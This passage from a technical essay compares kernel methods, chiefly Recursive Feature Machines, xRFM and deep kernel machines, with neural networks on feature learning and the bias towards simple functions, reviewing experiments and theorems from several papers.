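They also built a case where the ansatz fails. The target is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and all but about one in 100,000 inputs are the point (1, 1, 0, 0). At that point the target has a slope only along x₁ and x₂, so the AGOP is almost entirely about those two coordinates. The network must also represent x₃x₄, which has a coefficient fifty times larger, so most of its weight goes to x₃ and x₄. After training, the cosine similarity between WᵀW and the AGOP was below 0.068, compared with 0.994 for the FACT matrix. The ansatz fails here because the AGOP measures how much the function varies where the data are, while the weights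 also depend on what the network has to compute for rare inputs.

The theorem requires weight decay and describes only the end of training. For most of training, the FACT matrix correlates poorly with the weights, so the theorem explains little about how the features develop.

The choice between the two matrices hardly matters for prediction. When Boix-Adsera and colleagues ran the RFM on 120 small datasets from a public collection, its average accuracy was 85.1% with the AGOP and 85.2% with the FACT matrix, against 83.7% for a fixed Laplace kernel. This may be because, for kernels that depend on inner products, both matrices add up the same terms over pairs of training examples and differ only in how they weight each pair by similarity. On modular arithmetic, the two sets of weights were almost proportional.

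### Tables of data

The 1.4-point gain over a fixed kernel is modest, but progress on tabular data has been slow. Tabular data are records with named columns, such as a house's age, size and location. For years the standard tools have been gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees that each split on one column at a time. *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) adapted the RFM to tabular data with two main changes.

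The first was to give up rotation invariance. Mixing a house's age with its longitude makes no sense, so xRFM can use kernels whose distance treats each column separately. It can also keep only the diagonal of the AGOP, which rescales columns without mixing them.

The other change was to split the data. xRFM fits a quick RFM to a sample, takes the direction with the largest eigenvalue in its AGOP, and splits the dataset at the median along that direction. It repeats this until each part has at most about 60,000 examples, then trains a separate RFM on each part. Training time then grows only slightly faster than the number of examples, and each part gets its own features. In a synthetic test, the target depended on three columns when column 0 was positive and on three others when column 0 was negative. A single RFM would mark all seven columns as relevant. xRFM split on column 0 and found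 the right three columns on each side.

On a benchmark called TALENT, xRFM had the lowest error of 32 methods across 100 regression datasets and ranked third across 200 classification datasets. It did significantly better than kernel ridge regression and the original RFM on the regression tasks. On 17 larger datasets, with 70,000 to 500,000 examples, it came first in regression and second in classification. These 2025 rankings reflect the whole method, including heavy tuning of kernel shapes, so they don't isolate what the AGOP contributes.

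The case for the method is weaker in language models. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) trained RFMs to detect hallucinated answers from a model's internal activations. On one benchmark they reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 93.5% for logistic regression.

### Finding the directions before learning the function

The RFM relies on the gradients of a first fit that may be poor. In May 2026, Zhu, Davis and colleagues proved in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* that these gradients can reveal the relevant directions long before the predictor is accurate. Statisticians had estimated such directions from average gradients since the 1980s, but not with an ordinary kernel machine when the dimension is high and grows with the amount of data.

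In one of their test functions, the inputs have 100 coordinates and the target is z + (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24, where z = u·x for an unknown direction u. The linear and quartic terms each contribute half of its variance. On strings of 100 signs (±1), there are 3.9 million orthogonal quartic functions, so a fixed kernel needs millions of examples to learn the quartic half, but only a few hundred to learn the linear half. Given 1,000 examples, the kernel machine therefore learns roughly the function u·x, and its error stays at about half of the variance. But because the gradient of u·x is u, the AGOP is close to uuᵀ, and its leading eigenvector is the hidden direction.

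The theorem covers polynomial targets that depend on a fixed number of directions, with inputs drawn uniformly from strings of d signs. If the part of the target up to degree p involves every relevant direction, slightly more than d^p examples are enough for the leading eigenvectors of the AGOP to recover them all. Learning the whole target takes about d^q examples, where q is its full degree. The kernel's first fit thus finds the relevant directions, as the first gradient step does in the networks of Damian and colleagues.

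Convergence is slow, however. With d^1.5 examples, the error in the matrix shrinks roughly like d^(−1/4), so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many dimensions. The proof also requires the relevant directions to be spread over many coordinates, although recovery worked in experiments where they were not. A parity has no lower-degree part that reveals its signs, so the theorem does not guarantee any initial progress on parities.

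Zhu and colleagues then proved that the next round stretches the inputs along the relevant directions and leaves the rest almost unchanged. The number of examples this saves in the second fit is still a conjecture. In their experiments, five rounds substantially reduced both the test error and the error in the directions.

### When the learned matrix goes wrong

The quality of the matrix depends on how the data are arranged as well as how much there is. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin, 2026) studies addition modulo 61, where the label of a pair (a, b) is the remainder of a + b after division by 61. The input encodes each number as a 1 in one of 61 positions, so a fixed kernel treats any two different numbers as equally dissimilar and has no information that 3 comes between 2 and 4. An RFM trained on a random half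 of the 3,721 pairs gets all the others right.

Tomàs and colleagues then held out only the 61 doubles, such as (5, 5), and trained on everything else. Test accuracy was 0%, but it rose to 98% when they removed one more randomly chosen training pair.

The cause is a symmetry in the training set, which without the doubles consists entirely of mirror pairs, (a, b) and (b, a). The learned matrix then encodes only the fact that swapping the two numbers in a sum doesn't change the answer. This doesn't help with a double, which is its own mirror image. Removing a random pair breaks the symmetry by leaving its mirror image unmatched, while removing pairs together with their mirror images made no difference. In a reversed test, the RFM started from a matrix that encoded only the swap and was trained on a random half of the sums modulo 29. It was right on exactly those new pairs whose mirror images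 it had seen.

The title of their paper is a little too strong. With the symmetric training set unchanged, starting from a matrix that encodes a different symmetry of addition also gave 100% accuracy on the doubles. The amount of asymmetry needed also depends on the kernel. A quadratic kernel reached only 62% after 100 random pairs were removed, and 91% after 200 were removed. These results are experimental, and nobody has proved why removing a single pair is enough for the Gaussian kernel.

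Label noise does more damage. *K-Inverse-RFM* (Pasternak, 2025), a master's thesis on the same kind of arithmetic, found that networks stayed above 80% accuracy when up to 32% of the training labels were wrong. With 32% noise, the RFM was 68 points behind. To find out which half of the algorithm had failed, Pasternak gave a Laplace kernel machine the first-layer features of a network trained with 16% noise. It was almost perfect at every noise level tested, so the regression step can cope with wrong labels if the features are good, and the AGOP step is the one that fails. This is probably because a function that fits wrong labels has to be steep around them, and the AGOP averages those slopes with the useful ones. Transforming the labels before each fit closed 64% of the gap on average.

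### Deep kernel machines

An RFM only stretches its input, whereas a deep network builds new features layer upon layer. Deep kernel machines carry that over to kernels. In an infinitely wide network with fixed features, the similarity matrix of each layer follows from that of the layer below by a fixed formula. A deep kernel machine treats the matrix at each layer as something to learn. Training maximises

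(log-probability of the labels) − ν × (total deviation of the matrices from the formula),

where a standard measure of distance between Gaussian distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives the deviation. If ν is very large, the matrices stay where the formula puts them and the model is a fixed neural kernel. A smaller ν lets them move towards whatever similarities predict the labels.

Milsom, Anson and Aitchison (2024), in *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines*, applied this to images, using a model with the layout of a 20-layer ResNet. A full similarity matrix for all the positions in 50,000 images would be far too large, so the model learns similarities among 512 to 2,048 artificial reference points per layer and relates each image to those. Earlier versions overfitted. To counter this, stochastic kernel regularisation replaces each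 learned matrix during training with a random one that has the same average, much as dropout adds noise to a network. Removing it lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and made two of four runs crash.

| Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed neural kernel (Adlam and colleagues) | 91.2% | – |
| Earlier deep kernel machine | 92.7% | 72.1% |
| Deep kernel machine with the random matrices | 94.5% | 75.3% |
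| Network of the same design, Adam or a close variant | 94.6% | 74.1% |
| Network of the same design, stochastic gradient descent | 95.4% | 79.4% |

The 94.5% was a record for kernel methods in 2024. Milsom and colleagues take it as a sign that fixed neural kernels trail networks mainly because they don't learn representations. The comparison supports this but doesn't prove it, because the best fixed kernel came from a different architecture.

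It's also debatable how far this is still a kernel machine. The model has no hidden units, but it has learned linear maps between layers that act like convolutional filters. It also lacks the closed-form solution that first made kernels attractive to theorists. Instead, Adam trains all its parameters over 1,200 passes through the data, and each pass took almost six times as long as for the network.

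### One matrix for the whole dataset

In *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (August 2026), Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues found a kind of feature learning that an RFM with a single matrix cannot copy. Their data fall into K clusters, and the label depends on a single direction that changes from cluster to cluster. The first K coordinates of an input identify its cluster, and the relevant directions lie in the other K coordinates.

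The AGOP averages over all the clusters, so each of the K relevant directions gets 1/K of the total weight. The rescaled kernel is still rotation-invariant among those K coordinates, so it hasn't learned which direction matters in which cluster. Abedsoltan and colleagues proved that the RFM therefore fails even when given the true AGOP. The function that relates the label to the relevant direction is bounded and not constant, so it has components of arbitrarily high degree. The components of degree q lie in a space with about K^q dimensions, all of which the kernel treats alike. With K^A examples, for any fixed A, the machine misses everything of degree above A, so its error doesn't go to zero as K grows.

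A ReLU network avoids the problem with neurons that combine two jobs. Let v be the relevant direction of one cluster, and let the coordinate c equal 1 in that cluster and 0 in the others. Consider the unit

max(0, v·x + 10c − 10).

Inside its cluster, the neuron outputs max(0, v·x), an ordinary ReLU on the relevant direction. Elsewhere its input is v·x − 10, which is almost always negative, so it outputs zero. A network with a group of such neurons for each cluster can represent the whole target. The proof shows that about K⁷ examples are enough for the best-fitting network with a limit on its weights to learn the target.

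The theorem concerns that best fit, which gradient descent may not find. A separate theorem covers only the early phase of training and assumes unlimited data. It shows that if the starting weights are small enough, each neuron turns towards the plane spanned by one cluster's centre and its relevant direction. Together, the two theorems do not prove that a trained network beats the RFM. Abedsoltan and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis of a similar problem, in which an ordinary network failed to detect the clusters under conditions where a network with an explicit routing module succeeded.

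In the experiments with one or two clusters, the RFM did about as well as trained networks and much better than a fixed Laplace kernel. As the number of clusters rose to 50, its lead over the fixed kernel shrank, while the networks stayed ahead of both. In the ReLU networks trained on 50 clusters, 22% of the active neurons pointed almost entirely at one cluster's plane, and nearly all of these got more than half of their activation from that cluster. The networks were not given cluster labels or any explicit indication that there were clusters.

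This narrows down what networks have that kernels lack. Finding directions that matter across a whole dataset doesn't take hidden units or backpropagation, since an RFM does it with repeated kernel regression. Kernels can also handle clustered data when the clusters are known. When Abedsoltan and colleagues sorted the inputs by their true cluster and fitted a separate RFM to each, the RFMs predicted better than the networks. Grouping the inputs by which neurons of a trained network they activated, and fitting an RFM to each group, came close to the result with the true clusters. The hard part is dividing the input space into regions that need different features, and the networks did this in the same training run that learned the features. xRFM's tree is an attempt to do the same with kernels. The theorem covers only a single matrix, so it doesn't rule out that this works.

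## Do neural networks favour simple functions in a way kernels do not?

Learned features account for much of the advantage trained networks have over fixed kernels, but a network may have a useful bias even before training. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, argued that a network with randomly drawn weights mostly computes functions with short descriptions, and that this is the main reason networks generalise. They also argued that standard kernels lack this bias when inputs have many dimensions.

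### What random weights compute

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested a small network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and one binary output. The inputs can take 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can express almost all of them. The researchers drew the weights at random up to ten billion times, without training, and counted how often each function came up.

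The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(88.7r), so the most common one came up about once in 89 draws. If all functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never give the same one twice. If the formula holds for every function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude.

The common functions all had short descriptions. To measure this, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string, with the inputs in numerical order. The ideal measure is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it, but no algorithm can compute that, so they mainly used Lempel–Ziv complexity, which comes from file compression. It is computed by scanning the string and cutting it into pieces, each the shortest that has not appeared before. The score is the number of pieces, averaged over a forward and a backward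 scan, times log₂ 128 = 7. The string 0101…, which gives the last input bit, has three pieces (0, 1 and the rest) and scores 21. A string of 128 coin flips has around 21 pieces and scores about 150.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for simplicity as the explanation has five parts.

1. A function that random weights produce often must have a short description. At most 1/P functions can have a probability of P or more, so you can identify any of them by its place in a ranked list, which takes about log₂(1/P) bits. You also need a program that generates the list, but that is short, since it only has to run the network with different weights. Hence P(f) is at most 2^(−aK(f) + b), where K(f) is the estimated complexity and a and b don't depend on f.
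2. Random weights do produce some functions far more often than others. The inequality alone doesn't imply this, because it only limits the probability of complex functions. The evidence is the counting experiment.
3. The functions people want networks to learn have short descriptions.
4. Training finds each function that fits the data about as often as random weights would, if you kept only the draws that fit.
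5. A PAC-Bayes theorem then gives a guarantee. If P(U) is the probability that random weights label all n training examples correctly, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

−ln(1 − test error) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2n/δ)] / (n − 1).

For a convolutional network trained on 10,000 handwritten digits in two classes, the guarantee was an error of at most 13.4%, and the measured error was 2.3%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 48.5% and 32.0%. The first guarantee implies that P(U) was about 10⁻⁶²⁰, far larger than the 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ probability of getting all the labels right by flipping coins. When Valle Pérez and colleagues randomised some of the labels, the guaranteed maximum error rose along with the true error.

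The premise that real target functions are simple is the hardest to check. Valle Pérez and colleagues give general reasons to expect structure in the world, but do not settle which measure of complexity best captures it.

### The preference belongs to a kernel

To calculate P(U), Valle Pérez and colleagues used the Gaussian process with the NNGP kernel, which describes infinitely wide random networks. In that limit, the preference for simple functions therefore comes from the kernel. They checked the approximation on ten digits, using a network with 784 units per layer. Random weights produced the different labellings of the digits about as often as the Gaussian process predicted.

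Their argument against standard kernels concerns the Gaussian kernel. Suppose inputs lie in a d-dimensional cube of side 1 and the kernel has width 1/2. Points further apart than the width can have unrelated labels, so the cube splits into about 2^d cells, each of which can take either label. In ten dimensions there are 1,024 cells, and each favoured function has a probability of only about 2⁻¹⁰²⁴. In twenty dimensions there are about a million cells, and any guarantee from such a prior needs a comparable number of examples.

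The argument keeps the kernel's width fixed while the distances between typical inputs grow like √d. If the width grows at the same rate, the kernel favours low-degree polynomials, whose number grows like a power of d rather than exponentially. Belkin and colleagues' results with interpolating Gaussian machines on 784-pixel digits show that a suitable width can work well. The argument therefore applies to badly scaled kernels, and gives no reason to treat networks as different from well-scaled ones.

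Louis's group later moved towards this view. In the preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) doubted that differences between networks and their kernel limits could be the basic explanation of generalisation, because those kernels also have high capacity and generalise. In the version published in 2025, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, they attribute the same razor to NNGP kernels and other kernels derived from networks.

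### Sampling functions instead of training

Some theory supports the premise that training picks functions as random sampling would. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith and Le (2017) noted that if the noise in stochastic gradient descent were constant and equal in all directions, training would amount to a known method for drawing weights from a Bayesian posterior. Real gradient noise is neither, so the premise needs to be tested by experiment.

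In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a million copies of a fully connected network to tell odd digits from even ones. Each copy started from different random weights and stopped training as soon as it fitted all 10,000 training images. They identified the function each network learned by its labels on 100 test images, which can be labelled in about 10³⁰ ways. For comparison, they drew a million functions from the Gaussian process with the NNGP kernel, conditioned on the same training data.

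The networks' average test error was 1.88%, and the Gaussian process's was 1.61%. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of each sample, and each function's probabilities under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks.

The neural tangent kernel, which is meant to describe training, matched the trained networks less well. Its error was similar, at 1.69%, but about a third of the trained networks learned functions that did not appear in its samples. Mingard and colleagues suspect that the mismatch arises because the theory assumes infinitely small training steps.

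Agreement was broadly similar for convolutional networks on clothing photographs and a recurrent network on film reviews. But all these tasks had two classes and at most 100 test examples. In the digit experiment, the network's chances of misclassifying different test images were nearly independent. A function's probability is then roughly the product of its probabilities on each image, so the match mostly means that the same few images are hard for both the kernel and the network. The experiments don't cover tasks where networks clearly beat their kernels, such as CIFAR-10 with pooling.

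### Weakening the preference

Testing whether the preference for simple functions causes good generalisation requires changing only that preference. This is difficult with ReLU units, because the scale of the random weights hardly matters. But with the S-shaped tanh activation, larger weights make a deep network chaotic, so small changes in the input produce large changes in the output.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* applies this to the seven-bit problem, using ten-layer tanh networks. The networks were trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until they fitted them all, then tested on the other 64. At a weight scale of 1, the tanh network favoured similar functions to a ReLU network. At a scale of 8, it had a much higher test error on simple targets. Both did badly on very complex targets.

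Even the network with scale 8 was strongly biased towards simple functions, producing the simplest ones about 10²⁵ times more often than the average function. This was not enough to make simple functions likely overall, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of description. If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−K), the halving of probability cancels the doubling in number, and random weights are equally likely to give any level of complexity. If it is proportional to 2^(−0.9K), the functions of complexity 120 are together about a thousand times likelier than those of complexity 20.

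The same calculation predicts the complexity of the functions that training finds. It multiplies the probability of each complexity level by the chance that the best functions at that level fit all the training examples. The resulting distribution closely matched the complexities of 1,000 trained networks, for both weight scales and several targets.

But the weight scale is also a parameter of the NNGP kernel. With very large weights, a tanh unit outputs almost exactly −1 or 1, and a layer of such units turns a similarity of u between two inputs into (2/π) arcsin u. Ten layers reduce a similarity of 0.7 to about 0.01. In an infinitely wide network, the kernel would then be nearly flat and almost useless on new inputs. The 40-unit networks kept a stronger preference for simple functions than that kernel would have, but the experiment still varies a property that kernels can also have.

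### Smooth, low-degree and briefly describable

A kernel's simplicity bias isn't quite a preference for short descriptions. One line of code computes the parity of all seven bits, which is 1 when the number of 1s is odd. But if the bits are written as signs, the parity is, up to sign, the product of all seven, the only product of degree seven.

For a Gaussian kernel on such strings, the eigenvalue of a product of k signs is tanh(1/σ²)^k times that of a constant. It shrinks with every extra sign, so the parity has the smallest eigenvalue of all 128 products, whatever the width. The Laplace kernel has the same ranking, because it is a mixture of Gaussian kernels of different widths. The table uses a Gaussian kernel of width √7.

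| Function of seven bits | Lempel–Ziv score | Single-bit flips that change the output | Degree | Relative eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 7 | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| The last bit | 21 | 14% | 1 | 0.14 |
| Parity of all bits | 91 | 100% | 7 | 0.000001 |
| A random function | about 150 | about 50% | mixed | mixed |

The parity is as rough as a function can be, since flipping any one input bit changes its value. Even the Lempel–Ziv score overstates its complexity, because the scan doesn't detect the rule that generates the string. If you train the kernel machine on 127 of the 128 inputs with outputs of ±1 and no ridge, its prediction for the remaining input is about 50 times too large in magnitude and has the wrong sign.

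A function can also have a long description and still be easy for a kernel machine to learn. One example, on strings of 100 signs, adds up all 4,950 products of two signs, with a randomly chosen plus or minus in front of each product. It takes about 4,950 bits to describe, but a Gaussian kernel machine can learn it from several thousand examples because its degree is only two.

Fully connected NNGP kernels are also rotation-invariant and tend to favour low degrees, so wide random networks should rarely produce a long parity. This is consistent with the probability bound of Valle Pérez and colleagues, which only sets an upper limit. Under that bound, functions with long descriptions must be rare, but a function with a short description, such as a long parity, may be rare too.

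### The case for universal induction

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that low polynomial degree has no special standing as a definition of simplicity. In their example, which uses arithmetic modulo 19, an unknown function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, but x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits. At x = 0, the first function gives 0 and the second gives 9.

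The first function belongs to the 361 straight lines a₁x + a₀ and the second to the 361 functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, so low capacity doesn't determine which to choose. A rule favouring low-degree polynomials would choose the line, but it would fail badly on a function that is 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for all others, which a very short program can compute.

Experience can't justify a bias from scratch either. Inferring what future problems will be like from past ones is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies, because every possible next problem is compatible with all the earlier ones. A learner therefore needs a bias that doesn't come from data.

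The bias they propose is that of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that averages the predictions of all possible programs, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. A standard objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Ebtekar and colleagues answer it by measuring length relative to all the information the learner already has, including any available languages and data. They prove that, up to a constant, another predictor can do better only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the learner lacked. No computer can run the method, even with unlimited time, so it serves as a standard of comparison.

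The evidence that neural networks favour simple functions is partial. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that a wide network's weight space gives disproportionately large regions to functions that much narrower networks can also compute. A network with this preference could handle parity better than a kernel does. Seven ReLU units in one hidden layer are enough to compute the parity of seven bits, because parity depends only on the number of 1s and alternates between two values as that number rises. But narrow networks are not the same as short programs, and it is an open question whether the preference extends to all short programs and what it would mean for practical training.

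They also cite Jacot (2026), which, under certain assumptions, relates a norm of the weights in a residual network to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. Nobody knows whether practical optimisers minimise that norm. The argument is a good reason to think that some bias must come before data, but it is still a conjecture that networks approximate this particular bias.

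### Initial weights or training?

Even if random networks are biased towards simple functions, training might replace that bias with another. In 2018, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the weights of their trained networks had a variance about ten times smaller than they had assumed for their bounds. With the smaller variance, the bounds were worse than guessing, which they took as a possible sign that gradient descent adds a useful bias of its own.

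Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured how much the result of training depends on the scale of the initial weights. They trained nine-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with scales from 0.1 to 2.5 and recorded the gap between the best and worst average test accuracy. These are the gaps when each step used 128 images:

| Training method | Gap in test accuracy |
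|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 points |
| Adam, AdamW or Muon, learning rate 0.001 | 4.0 to 4.7 points |
| Stochastic gradient descent, learning rate 0.01, strong weight decay | 0.3 points |
| Stochastic gradient descent, well-tuned standard recipe | 0.0 points |

In the first row, networks at every scale classified more than 99.5% of the training images correctly, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 barely changed the gap. Likewise, gradient descent on a kernel machine removes the effect of the initial weights only if there is a ridge. Das and colleagues conclude that the bias that matters in practice is the architecture's preference after training has modified it.

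This seems to conflict with the 2025 result on seven-bit functions, where gradient descent could not make up for a poor initial bias. But in that study training stopped as soon as the networks fitted the data, which left little time for the initial bias to fade.

The ResNet experiment is also a weak test of which functions the networks favour at initialisation. These networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, so multiplying a normalised layer's weights by a constant doesn't change the function it computes. The initial scale mostly affects how much each training step changes the weights' direction. With large initial weights and small steps, the features barely change, so the poor accuracy in the first row may result from training close to the fixed-feature regime.
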